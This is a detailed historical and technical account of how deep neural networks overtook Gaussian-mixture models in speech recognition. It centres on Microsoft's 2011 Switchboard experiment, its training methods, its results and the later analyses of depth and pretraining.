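Word errors fell by an average of 20% with the grammar and 11% without it. On the February 1991 sentences, the word error rate with the grammar fell from 6.1% to 5.0%, still worse than the 3.8% of Decipher's context-dependent mixtures. Sixteen broad classes describe context crudely compared with thousands of triphones, yet using them more than quadrupled the computation needed for recognition.

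Fritsch and Finke, of the University of Karlsruhe and Carnegie Mellon University, took the split much further in *ACID/HNN* (1998). Their Janus recogniser had 24,000 HMM states, and they considered training one network with that many outputs "prohibitive", so they grouped the states into a tree by acoustic similarity and put a small network at every branching point. The network at the root gave probabilities for ten large groups of states, a network in each group gave probabilities for its subgroups, and so on for five levels. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the probability of a single state. The tree contained 4,046 networks with 2.8 million weights, an average of roughly 700 each.

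Fritsch and Finke trained the tree on about 170 hours of Switchboard conversations. Its word error rate was 33.3% on Switchboard calls and 43.9% on CallHome, and speaker adaptation lowered these to 31.8% and 43.3%. This was competitive with the best systems of the time, which had error rates between 30% and 40% in NIST's evaluations. The Gaussian version of Janus had tied for first place in the 1997 evaluation, but Fritsch and Finke did not report its error rate on the same calls, so it is unclear which version was better.

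Hybrid systems had handled both conversation and thousands of states well before 2011. No one had yet tried one large network in which all the states share hidden layers. Every frame of speech helps to train the hidden units in such a network, whereas in a tree of networks, those near the bottom learn only from the few frames that reach their branch.

### Networks that feed a Gaussian mixture

By 2000 the Gaussian systems had tied triphones, speaker adaptation and discriminative training, and a group that switched to a hybrid would have had to give up or rebuild most of this. Ellis, Hermansky and Sharma (2000), in *Tandem connectionist feature extraction for conventional HMM systems*, proposed a way to add a neural network while keeping these methods. In a tandem system, a network estimates phone probabilities for each frame, and a Gaussian-mixture recogniser uses them as features. The system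 first takes logarithms of the probabilities and applies principal component analysis, a linear transformation that removes correlations and lets the least informative dimensions be dropped. It then usually appends the result to the standard features.

Early gains did not always carry over to stronger recognisers. *Tandem investigations* (Ellis, 2001) tested tandem features on noisy spontaneous speech with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. They did much better than standard features with context-independent Gaussian models, but the differences disappeared with context-dependent models and MLLR adaptation. Ellis added that the comparison was "not quite fair" to the new features.

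Tandem features helped in one of the full-scale systems of the EARS programme. For SRI's entry in the autumn 2004 evaluation, Zhu, Stolcke and colleagues trained two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on 1,800 hours of speech, as they report in *Using MLP features in SRI's conversational speech recognition system* (2005). One network covered nine frames, or about a tenth of a second. The other covered 51 frames, about half a second, and took as input the energy in separate frequency bands. The system merged their phone probabilities, with weights that depended on how uncertain each network's output was. The features reduced the word error rate by 2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 10%, compared with a similar system without them. *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006) describes the joint recogniser of SRI, ICSI and the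 University of Washington, in which the features remained one of many components.

These networks had been trained on about six times as much speech as the Switchboard training set contains, so the amount of data did not in itself make training impossible. But they only distinguished between phones, and Gaussian mixtures still scored thousands of tied states.

A later variant, bottleneck features, came closer to the deep networks of 2011. Renals (2018), in the lecture *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 1*, gives the example of a 2008 design by František Grézl and Petr Fousek. It had three hidden layers, and the values of the very narrow middle layer became the features for a Gaussian system. The number of features no longer depended on the number of outputs, so the network could learn to distinguish parts of phones as well as whole phones. Speech recognition systems therefore already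 used networks with several hidden layers, though as a source of features.

### Why Gaussian mixtures stayed ahead

By the late 1990s, hybrid neural network systems made far more errors than Gaussian systems. Renals cites a 1998 test on broadcast news in which a combination of three hybrid systems had a word error rate of 20.8%, compared with 13.5% for the best Gaussian system.

Training time was one reason. The basic training algorithm for Gaussian mixtures can divide the recordings among many computers. Each computer adds up statistics for its share, and the model is updated once per pass from the combined totals. A network's weights change after every frame or small batch of frames, and each change depends on the one before, so the work is hard to divide. In 1999 the largest network Ellis described in *ASR for TICSP* had 2.5 million weights and took 24 days to train on special hardware.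 Ellis's data came to at most 74 hours of speech. Ellis attributed most of the recent improvements in recognition to larger training sets, which favoured methods that could train on them quickly.

Fritsch and Finke thought context was a "much more critical" problem than training time. Each state in a Gaussian system has its own mixture, so adding states to model context creates no new kind of problem. But a network estimates all its outputs jointly, and every additional state makes the whole network larger. Many groups avoided this problem by leaving context out.

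*Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) lists speaker adaptation and discriminative training as two further advantages of Gaussian systems. Nobody could adapt a network to a speaker from two minutes of speech as well as MLLR could adapt a Gaussian system. When Fritsch and Finke retrained parts of their tree for each speaker, errors fell by 5% overall but rose for some speakers with little data. Discriminative training had been an argument for networks in 1990, but MMI and MPE later brought it to large Gaussian systems. Those methods compare whole transcripts, whereas the standard hybrid method compared phones one frame at a time.

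Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, emphasize depth more. They argue that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the 1990s could train networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of data, and that networks with one hidden layer were not good enough to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures. This account comes from four research groups that had just succeeded with deep networks. The voice-search experiment some of them had run earlier suggests that the choice of outputs mattered at least as much as depth.

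### Deep belief networks and phone recognition

In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto applied deep networks to TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences with hand-labelled phones. They first trained a deep belief network, which learns the structure of the sound one layer at a time without labels. They then used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training with labels.

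The TIMIT task is to recognise the sequence of phones rather than words. Hinton and colleagues list a phone error rate of 22.4% for a six-layer network of this type, and 20.7% for an eight-layer one that took frequency-band energies directly as input. The best earlier result in their list is 24.4%. At about the same time, researchers at IBM reached 21.7% with a discriminatively trained Gaussian system, so deep networks did not have a clear lead even on this task. The networks still predicted context-independent phone states. Hinton and colleagues caution that gains on TIMIT often fail to carry over to large vocabularies and less controlled recordings.

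### The voice-search experiment

Dahl then interned at Microsoft Research, where he worked with Dong Yu, Li Deng and Alex Acero on recordings from Bing mobile voice search, which let people look up businesses and places by speaking into a phone. Their paper, *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011), describes a hybrid that differed from earlier context-dependent ones in two ways. Its network was deep, and it had one output for each tied triphone state, without splitting the state into phone and context.

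The training set was 24 hours of speech (32,057 utterances) with noise, music, accents and hesitations. A Gaussian-mixture system trained on the same speech supplied 761 tied states and the frame labels. The network took in 11 frames of 39 features each and had five hidden layers of 2,048 units. Because queries averaged only 2.1 words, Dahl and colleagues measured the share of sentences recognised entirely correctly. On the 12,758 test utterances, this was 69.6% for the network and 63.8% for the best Gaussian system, which used MPE training. Sentence errors therefore fell from 36.2% to 30.4%, a relative reduction of 16%, which is not directly comparable with the 33% reduction in word errors on Switchboard.

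Dahl and colleagues also varied the design one part at a time and measured sentence accuracy on a separate development set.

| Acoustic model | Outputs | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures with MPE training | 761 tied triphone states | 65.5% |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | States of phones without context | 64.2% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 761 tied triphone states | 68.0% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer of 16,000 units | 761 tied triphone states | 68.6% |
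| Network, 3 hidden layers | 761 tied triphone states | 69.6% |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | 761 tied triphone states | 70.3% |
| The same, with improved frame labels and transition probabilities | 761 tied triphone states | 71.8% |

With three hidden layers, changing the outputs from plain phone states to tied triphone states added 5.4 points. Going from one hidden layer to five added 2.3. A network with one very wide hidden layer did worse than the five-layer network despite having slightly more weights, so the benefit of depth did not come only from size. With plain phone states as outputs, even the three-layer network did worse than the Gaussian system. With tied triphone states, an old-fashioned network with one hidden layer and no pretraining was 2.5 points better than the Gaussian system.

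That one-layer network has about 2.4 million weights, almost the same number as the largest network Ellis described in 1999. Hardware of the late 1990s could probably have trained it on 24 hours of speech. For this task at least, the assumption that one network could not handle so many outputs seems to have held hybrids back more than a lack of computing power did. A conversational system would have needed much more computing power, because the output layer alone would need about 12 million weights for 6,000 tied states, and there was far more speech to train on.

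By 2011 researchers could use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. In the Microsoft experiment, training was about 30 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. The full procedure still took about four days, and Dahl and colleagues could not easily spread it over several machines. At the same rate, 300 hours of Switchboard would have taken about 50 days, not counting the extra time for a larger output layer. Dahl and colleagues expected, however, that larger training sets might need fewer passes through the data.

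A follow-up experiment doubled the transcribed speech to 48 hours and raised test accuracy from 69.6% to 71.7%. According to Hinton and colleagues, nobody before the Switchboard work had trained a deep-network hybrid on more speech or with more than hundreds of tied states. Nobody had tried one on long stretches of conversation either. Voice-search users say two or three words and know that a machine is listening, whereas Switchboard speakers talk to each other for minutes at a time. Short queries also give a recogniser little speech from which to adapt to a voice, so the voice-search test did not show how a deep network would compare with a Gaussian system adapted to the speaker.

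## The 2011 Microsoft experiment

Seide, Li and Yu's Switchboard recogniser was a larger version of the voice-search system. In a short summary of the work, Seide and colleagues report that they increased the training speech from 24 hours to 309, the tied triphone states from 761 to 9,304, and the hidden layers from five to seven, with up to nine in some tests. According to Hinton and colleagues, the team used the voice-search training recipe unchanged.

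Dong Yu presented the voice-search results at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in October 2010. According to a 2014 Microsoft Research article, Frank Seide and a colleague there had already built a system that translated phone calls as people spoke, so Seide had an immediate use for a better recogniser of conversation. *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) reports that Seide joined the project and that Gang Li helped apply the model and its training software to the much larger Switchboard data set. They hoped to cut errors by 16% to 20%, about as much as in voice search. Training produced a slightly better network every few hours, and Seide impatiently tested each one. The reduction passed 20%, kept growing and settled at more than 30%.

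### The network

To score one frame of speech, the network takes in 11 frames, the current one and five on either side. Each frame has 39 features, so there are 429 inputs. They pass through seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and every unit computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, as in the hybrid networks of the 1990s. The output layer has one unit for each of the 9,304 tied states and uses a function called softmax:

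P(s | x) = exp(z_s) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here x stands for the 11 frames and z_s is the weighted sum going into the output for state s. Softmax makes the outputs positive and scales them to add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. With three states and weighted sums of 2, 1 and 0, the outputs would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The network has 45.1 million weights, with about 0.9 million connecting the inputs to the first hidden layer, 25.2 million between hidden layers, and 19.1 million leading to the output layer. The output layer alone is about eight times as large as the biggest network that Ellis described in 1999. In a follow-up paper of December 2011, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier acoustic model with such a large softmax output layer.

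### Scaled likelihoods

Like earlier hybrids, the recogniser has to convert the network's output P(s | x) into a substitute for p(x | s), which the Viterbi search needs. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | s) = P(s | x) × p(x) / P(s)

P(s), the prior probability of the state, is simply its share of the training frames. The remaining factor, p(x), is hard to compute, but it is the same for every state at a given frame. It raises or lowers the scores of all paths equally and cannot affect which path wins, so the recogniser leaves it out and uses the scaled likelihood:

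P(s | x) / P(s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the training frames belong to a silence state and 0.02% to a state from the middle of some vowel. For a certain frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.30 and the vowel a probability of 0.02. The scaled likelihoods are

silence: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

vowel: 0.02 / 0.0002 = 100

The network's output for silence is 15 times its output for the vowel, but the vowel's scaled likelihood is 33 times that of silence. Given the sound, the vowel state is 100 times as probable as it was before, and silence only three times as probable. Without the division, the frequency of common states would be counted twice, because the lexicon and the language model already account for how common each word and its sounds are. Hinton and colleagues note that the division has little effect on some tasks but can be important when the labels are very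 unevenly distributed, such as when many frames are silent.

### What the two recognisers had in common

The Gaussian-mixture recogniser in the comparison had 40 Gaussians for each of the same 9,304 states, for a total of 372,160 Gaussians and 29.4 million parameters. The team first trained it in the ordinary way and then with BMMI, the discriminative method from 2008. Using more than 40 Gaussians per state did not improve the result of ordinary training.

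To build the other recogniser, the team took this system, replaced the mixtures with the network's scaled likelihoods and, as Seide and colleagues put it, left "everything else the same". Both recognisers therefore used

- the same 39 features per frame, which HLDA had reduced from 52
- the same three-state models of triphones, with the same tying
- the same 58,000-word lexicon
- the same trigram language model, trained on the transcripts of 2,000 hours of Fisher calls and on written text, with a perplexity of 84 on the test speech
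- single-pass, speaker-independent recognition.

With this design, the whole difference in error rate comes from how the two acoustic models score a frame. That makes the comparison easier to interpret than those in the NIST evaluations, where systems differed in dozens of ways and nobody could attribute the gap between two of them to one component.

The network had about 50% more parameters than the Gaussian mixtures. It also took neighbouring frames as direct input, whereas the mixtures received information about them only through rates of change. Larger mixtures would probably not have closed the gap, since using more than 40 Gaussians per state brought no improvement. The number of tied states, however, favoured the Gaussian system. *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Eversole and colleagues, 2012) reports that 9,304 states were best for the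 mixtures, whereas a network of the same depth did better with 32,000.

The language model was trained on about six times as many hours of conversation as the acoustic models, and those conversations came from the same collection as the FSH test calls. Both error rates, 27.4% and 18.5%, would probably have been higher with only the Switchboard recordings and transcripts for training.

Keeping the old states also let companies continue using speech software in which they had invested heavily, as Microsoft Research pointed out in 2014. The software required a score for each tied state, and the network supplied those scores.

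### Labels and pretraining

The team first trained the Gaussian system on the 309 hours and used its forced alignment to label the roughly 111 million frames.

Hinton and colleagues give two reasons why a network with many layers is hard to train from random weights. The signals used to adjust the weights can differ greatly in size between layers, and a network with so many weights can fit accidental features of its training examples. The Microsoft team therefore used restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) for pretraining, in which each hidden layer first learns regularities in the sound without labels.

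An RBM has a set of visible units, which hold the data, and a set of hidden units. Every visible unit has a connection to every hidden unit, but there are no connections within either set. In the simplest version all units are either on (1) or off (0), and each combination of visible values v and hidden values h has an energy:

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

The constants aᵢ and bⱼ make individual units more or less likely to be on, and the weight wᵢⱼ rewards or penalises units i and j for being on together. Combinations with low energy are more probable:

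p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers train the model to give the real data a high probability. Doing this exactly is impractical because it requires averages over everything the model could generate, so they use a shortcut called contrastive divergence.

Contrastive divergence starts by setting the visible units to a training example. The software computes each hidden unit's probability of being on, and switches it on or off at random with that probability. It then works backwards from the hidden units to a reconstruction of the example, and computes the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. Each weight changes by

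Δwᵢⱼ = ε × (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

The angle brackets denote averages over a batch of examples, and ε is a small number that controls the size of the step. If units i and j are on together in 60% of the training examples but only 45% of the reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.15ε. The weight stops changing when the two percentages are equal. The hidden units come to represent patterns that occur often in speech, because they could not otherwise reconstruct the data.

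Speech features are real numbers, so the first RBM used visible units with a Gaussian distribution. Before training it, the team scaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then froze the trained RBM's weights and used the values of its hidden units as the data for a second RBM, repeating the process up to the seventh layer. They went through the 309 hours of speech twice for the first layer and once for each of the others.

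The weights of an RBM can serve directly as the weights of a network because the probability that an RBM's hidden unit is on, given the visible units, equals the value that a hidden unit in the network computes from the same inputs and weights. The team stacked the seven sets of weights and added a softmax layer with random weights on top to form a complete network, ready to train with the labels. Later experiments by the same group showed that pretraining helped but was not essential.

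### Back-propagation, realignment and pruning

The main training adjusted all the layers together to raise the probability of the correct state at every frame. The quantity to maximise was

D = Σₜ log P(sₜ | xₜ)

where sₜ is the label of frame t. If the network gives the correct state a probability of 0.2, its output receives an error signal of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which pushes it up. Every other output receives a signal equal to minus its own probability, and these add up to −0.8. Back-propagation then carries the signals down through the network. The signal for a hidden unit with value y is the weighted sum of the signals in the layer above, multiplied by y(1 − y). Each weight changes in proportion to the signal at its upper end times the value at its lower end. The factor y(1 − y) is never more than a quarter, so signals can fade on the way down through many layers. This is one reason why good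 starting weights help.

The software updated the weights after every mini-batch of about 1,000 frames, or ten seconds of speech, though the mini-batches were a quarter of that size at the start. One sweep through the training data therefore took more than 100,000 updates. Each update also included a share of the previous ones, with older updates counting less. This technique, called momentum, was meant to keep single mini-batches from pulling the weights back and forth. After three sweeps, the team cut the step size 40-fold.

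Mini-batches work best when their frames come from across the training data. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so a batch taken from one utterance is a biased sample of speech. When Chen and colleagues at Microsoft used whole utterances as mini-batches, the word error rate was 1.4 points higher. The full data set did not fit in memory, so the team kept 48 hours of speech in memory at a time, drew frames at random from it, and gradually moved this window through the data.

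Once, partway through training, the team put the network into the recogniser and repeated the forced alignment. The network located the states more accurately than the Gaussian mixtures had, which gave better labels for the rest of training.

The last step was to remove small weights. Seide and colleagues found that doing this early was harmful, so they waited until the network had been through the data at least four times. They then set every weight below a threshold to zero and continued training. From then on, they held at zero any weight smaller than half the threshold, which kept the small weights from reappearing but spared larger ones that had shrunk a little. This removed about two-thirds of the weights and left 15.2 million, about half the number of parameters in the Gaussian system. The error rate fell slightly. Yu, Deng and colleagues developed the idea further in *Exploiting Sparseness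 In Deep Neural Networks For Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), aiming to make networks smaller and faster.

### A month of computing

The final network had gone through the training data about 20 times, which took about 30 days of processing. Chang says about 20 days, perhaps because that figure leaves out realignment or pruning. Both figures are lower than the roughly 50 days that extrapolating from the voice-search experiment would give for 300 hours of speech, even though this network was larger.

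The team used Nvidia Tesla graphics processors with 448 cores each. With mini-batches, most of the work is multiplying large matrices. To compute one hidden layer, for example, the software multiplies a 1,000 × 2,048 matrix, which holds 2,048 values for each of 1,000 frames, by a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of weights. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so hundreds of cores can work on different entries at once. With about 45 million weights and 111 million frames, 20 sweeps take roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, counting both the forward and backward calculations.

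More hardware would not have helped much, because servers sharing the work would have had to combine their results after every mini-batch. Chen and colleagues calculated that for a network with 100 million weights, each server would have to send 400 megabytes of proposed changes and receive 400 megabytes of new weights about twice a second. Seide's team instead divided each layer between two graphics processors in one machine, but these had to exchange the values of every layer, so the second processor increased the speed by only 25%.

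By 2012 the Microsoft researchers had a better method. They gave each processor different layers, so that one could work on the upper layers while another computed the lower layers for the next mini-batch. This meant the weights were always slightly out of date when the changes arrived, but accuracy did not suffer as long as the delay was short. Four processors trained the network 3.3 times as fast as one. The speedup was useful because the group's largest network of that year, trained on 2,000 hours of speech, had taken 59 days on a single processor. For the 2011 experiment, Seide and colleagues depended on Tesla servers that belonged to another Microsoft group, and they wrote that the work would have been impossible without them.

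### Results

The team used the SWB half of Hub5'00 to develop the system and the FSH half of RT03S as the main test. They also tested both recognisers on four sets of recordings less similar to the training speech. The table gives the published word error rates.

| Test set | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT03S, FSH (strangers on the telephone) | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
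| Hub5'00, SWB (strangers on the telephone) | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| RT03S, SW (mobile phones) | 37.6% | 27.5% | 27% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | 26% |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | 28% |

The network made about 1,600 fewer errors than the mixtures on the 21,400 words of the SWB calls. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The team discovered only after publishing the first paper that 36 of the 40 speakers in the SWB test calls also appear in the training data, in other conversations. A network with millions of weights might have learned to recognise those particular voices. But the relative reduction was just as large on the FSH calls, which share no speakers with the training data. Seide and colleagues took this as reassurance that the overlap had not distorted their results.

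The relative reductions in errors were smaller on the less similar recordings, but still substantial. Seide and colleagues report reductions of 22% to 28% across the four sets. Three of the sets had reductions of 26% to 28%, so the 22% must belong to the fourth, a second collection of voicemail. The teleconferences are a particularly demanding test because the recordings contain higher frequencies than a telephone transmits, and neither recogniser had trained on such speech. In percentage points, the network gained more on mobile calls (10.1) and teleconferences (9.5) than on FSH (8.9), because there were more errors to remove. The relative advantage shrank by about a fifth when the recordings changed, which suggests that the network had partly adapted to the sound of Switchboard calls but had mostly learned patterns that hold for speech in general.

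All these figures are for recognisers that make one pass and do not adapt to the speaker. Microsoft's best adapted Gaussian system, trained on far more speech, had already reached 18.6% on FSH.

### The announcement and first reception

Seide, Li and Yu presented the paper on 29 August 2011 at Interspeech, a large speech research conference, in Florence. Microsoft published Chang's feature the same day. In it, Chang called the work a "research breakthrough" and the 18.5% error rate "astonishing". Seide told Chang that very few individual technologies in speech recognition had ever brought improvements of this size. The main comparison was accurate, but Chang also wrote that the results were a third more accurate than those of conventional systems. Errors fell by a third, while accuracy, measured as 100% minus the word error rate, rose from 72.6% to 81.5%, or by about an eighth.

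Chang described the largest of the networks as having more than 66 million connections. That figure matches an 11-layer network the team also trained, which did barely better on the SWB calls than the seven-layer network behind the headline result.

Seide cautioned that the work was "still in the research stages" and that the main remaining problem was how to train on tens of thousands of hours of speech. The Next Web's *Microsoft to unveil a ‘breakthrough’ in speech recognition* (2011) repeated the 33% figure but also stressed that this was a research project, and called it one important step.

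In June 2012, within a year of the experiment, Microsoft added deep networks to its Audio Video Indexing Service, which makes recordings searchable by what people say in them. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) describes it as the first commercial product from any company to use deep networks for speech recognition. The new version made 10% to 20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian-mixture methods and needed about 30% less processing time. Errors fell by much less than the 33% in the experiment, probably because the new version was compared with systems that adapt to the speaker by going through each recording several times, which would also explain the shorter processing time.

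The result reached a wider public through a demonstration on 25 October 2012 in Tianjin, China. Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a talk in English while a computer displayed his words on a screen, translated them into Chinese and spoke the translation in an imitation of his voice. Rashid wrote in a later blog post, *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, that deep networks had reduced word errors by over 30%, from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight. He called this the most dramatic change in accuracy since the introduction of hidden Markov models in 1979.

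One wrong word in seven or eight is an error rate of 12.5% to 14%, clearly lower than the 18.5% of 2011. Rashid was presenting the latest version of the technology. The closest published result is 14.4%, which Chen and colleagues measured on the SWB calls in 2012 with a larger network and 2,000 hours of training speech.

In *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, Markoff (2012) reported the demonstration on the front page of The New York Times, along with deep networks' successes in image recognition and drug discovery. Yann LeCun, a neural-network researcher at New York University, told Markoff that such jumps in accuracy were "very rare indeed". Markoff also quoted Rashid's admission that the software was still far from perfect.

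Microsoft was less careful about the comparison in its later accounts. In a set of slides, Microsoft Research (2013) claimed that the research community had made no improvement for more than ten years before Microsoft cut the error rate from about 23% to under 15%. The claim of no improvement is wrong, since errors on NIST's 2003 test fell by a fifth in a single year. Microsoft also didn't name the test set for its two error rates. If they are for the SWB calls, they seem to compare a Gaussian system trained on 309 hours of speech (23.6%) with a network trained on 2,000 hours, so some of the improvement would come from the additional speech.

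The 2014 article from Microsoft Research gave the eventual gain as 42%, again without stating a baseline. The nearest figure in the 2011 papers is a 41% reduction on the SWB calls, from 28.7% to 17.0%, but it is measured against a Gaussian system without HLDA or discriminative training. Seide and colleagues considered this comparison unfair because both techniques were standard by then.

Other researchers quickly took up the method. The International Conference on Acoustics, Speech, and Signal Processing, one of the field's main annual conferences, had three papers on deep neural networks in 2010 and almost a hundred in 2014.

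## Which changes in the network produced the gain

Adding hidden layers produced most of the gain. Seide and colleagues started with a network that had one hidden layer, made one change at a time and measured the word error rate after each.

| Acoustic model | SWB | FSH |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures with discriminative training | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer of 4,634 units, one frame as input | 26.0% | 29.4% |
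| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network, 7 hidden layers of 2,048 units | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same, after realignment | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| The same, after removing small weights | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a one-layer network that took one frame as input gave an error rate of 26.0% on the SWB calls. This was close to the 26.5% of the mixtures before discriminative training, but well worse than the 23.6% they reached with it. Adding the neighbouring frames to the input then reduced the network's errors by 14%, which Seide and colleagues describe as nearly twice the benefit that Gaussian systems get from neighbouring frames through methods such as fMPE.

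Widening the window further does not necessarily reduce word errors. In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) trained a network of 100 million weights on 300 hours of Switchboard. When they widened the window from 10 neighbouring frames on each side to 20, the network labelled 86% of held-out frames correctly instead of 79%, but its word error rate on SWB rose from 14.5% to 14.9%.

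Going from one layer to seven accounts for about 70% of the total gain on both test sets (5.3 of 7.5 points on SWB and 6.1 of 8.9 on FSH). This share might have been different if the team had made the changes in another order, because neighbouring frames could help a deep network more or less than a shallow one.

In *Investigation of Deep Neural Networks (DNN) for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, Pan, Liu and colleagues found relative error reductions of about 25% to 30% on several tasks, so the overall gain was not limited to Microsoft or to Switchboard.

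### Depth against width

The one-layer and seven-layer networks in the table both have 45.1 million weights, so the number of weights does not explain the difference between them. Seide and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping each at 2,048 units, and tried one very wide layer. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Weights | WER on SWB |
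|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 20 million | 24.2% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 24 million | 20.4% |
| 3 | 2,048 | 28 million | 18.4% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 33 million | 17.8% |
| 5 | 2,048 | 37 million | 17.2% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 45 million | 17.1% |
| 9 | 2,048 | 54 million | 17.0% |
| 1 | 16,000 | 156 million | 22.1% |

Adding the second and third layers accounted for 5.8 points of the 7.2-point reduction in error rate, and layers beyond the fifth had almost no effect. The wide network had more than six times as many weights as the two-layer network, but its error rate was 1.7 points higher.

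Going from one layer to five removed 29% of the word errors on Switchboard, whereas it had removed only 7% of the sentence errors in voice search. These measures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. The Switchboard training set was 13 times the size of the one for voice search, which may have helped the network make better use of the extra layers.

A deep network also shares more of its weights among the tied states than a shallow one does. In the one-layer network with 4,634 units, 43 million of the 45 million weights lead to the output layer, and each of those is used for a single tied state. The seven-layer network has 26 million weights below its output layer, and all the states share them. Some of the benefit of depth may come from this sharing, since speech from every state helps to train the shared weights.

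Maas and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 2,100 hours of speech from Switchboard and Fisher. They used rectified linear units, a newer type of hidden unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. They varied the number of layers but kept the total number of weights fixed. Their Gaussian-mixture recogniser had a word error rate of 21.9% on SWB, and the networks had the following rates.

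| Weights | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 21.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 16.3% |
| 100 million | 19.8% | 16.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| 200 million | 19.6% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

Maas and colleagues found the same pattern as in 2011 with seven times as much speech and a different kind of unit. A one-layer network with 200 million weights did worse than a three-layer network with 36 million. On the Switchboard half of the 2003 test, the one-layer networks all had error rates of at least 42.4%, compared with 39.5% for the Gaussian mixtures and 37.4% or less for the five-layer networks. Seven-layer networks classified single frames slightly less accurately than five-layer ones, even on the training speech, which the researchers took as a sign that very deep networks are harder to train.

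Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013), in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, offer an explanation of why depth helps. They think of the network as two parts that training adjusts together. The hidden layers turn the sound into new features, and the softmax layer is a simple classifier that assigns those features to tied states. With more layers, they argue, the features become less sensitive to small differences in the sound. If the inputs to a layer change by small amounts δᵢ, the output yⱼ of a unit changes by approximately

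δ′ⱼ ≈ yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) × Σᵢ wᵢⱼδᵢ

The factor yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), which also weakens the error signals in back-propagation, is close to zero for the many units whose values are near 0 or 1. Most weights are also small. In a six-layer network trained on 30 hours of Switchboard, 98% of the weights above the first layer were between −0.5 and 0.5. A small change in the sound therefore shrinks, on average, at each layer. For some inputs the change grows, as it must near the boundary between two states for the network to distinguish them.

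Smaller differences in the higher layers did not ensure good recognition unless the network had been trained on the same kind of variation. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on voice-search recordings with frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, then removed everything above 4,000 hertz from the test recordings. The average distance between the network's values for the full and reduced versions of a frame fell from 13.3 in the first hidden layer to 5.3 in the seventh. The word error rate was still 53.5% on the reduced recordings, compared with 27.5% on the full ones. The rate on the reduced recordings fell to 29.3% when the training speech included recordings with the same reduced range.

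### Pretraining and realignment

After the voice-search experiment, Dahl and colleagues expected pretraining to become more important as networks got deeper. In their tests, pretraining made almost no difference with one hidden layer, but with two it raised sentence accuracy from 68.2% to 69.5%.

On Switchboard, pretraining helped less in networks with more than three layers. It lowered the word error rate by nearly 2 points with two or three layers, but by only 0.3 points with seven, from 17.4% to 17.1%. Even without pretraining, the seven-layer network made 26% fewer errors than the Gaussian mixtures.

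Seide and colleagues attribute pretraining's smaller benefit in deeper networks to the approximations used in pretraining with restricted Boltzmann machines. Contrastive divergence and the use of average values in place of on-or-off states both introduce errors that build up from layer to layer. Error rates also levelled off near 17% with or without pretraining, so there may simply have been less left to gain in the deeper networks.

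The team also developed an alternative, discriminative pretraining, which uses the frame labels from the start:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer to predict the tied states, stopping after a single sweep through the data.
2. Discard the softmax layer, and put a new hidden layer and a new softmax layer on top, both with random weights.
3. Train the whole network for another sweep, and repeat until it has the desired number of layers.

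The main training then begins as usual. In an earlier version, the team trained each intermediate network until it stopped improving, and the results came close to those of the Boltzmann machines. Stopping early and changing the weights in large steps worked better, and with seven layers it gave a word error rate 0.3 points lower than the Boltzmann machines did. The method is also simpler because it needs only back-propagation.

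Pretraining contributed little to the reduction in errors on Switchboard, although it helped revive interest in deep networks. Maas and colleagues wrote in 2014 that starting from random weights gave nearly the same results as pretraining when the training set was large. Hinton and colleagues expected pretraining to remain useful for languages with little transcribed speech.

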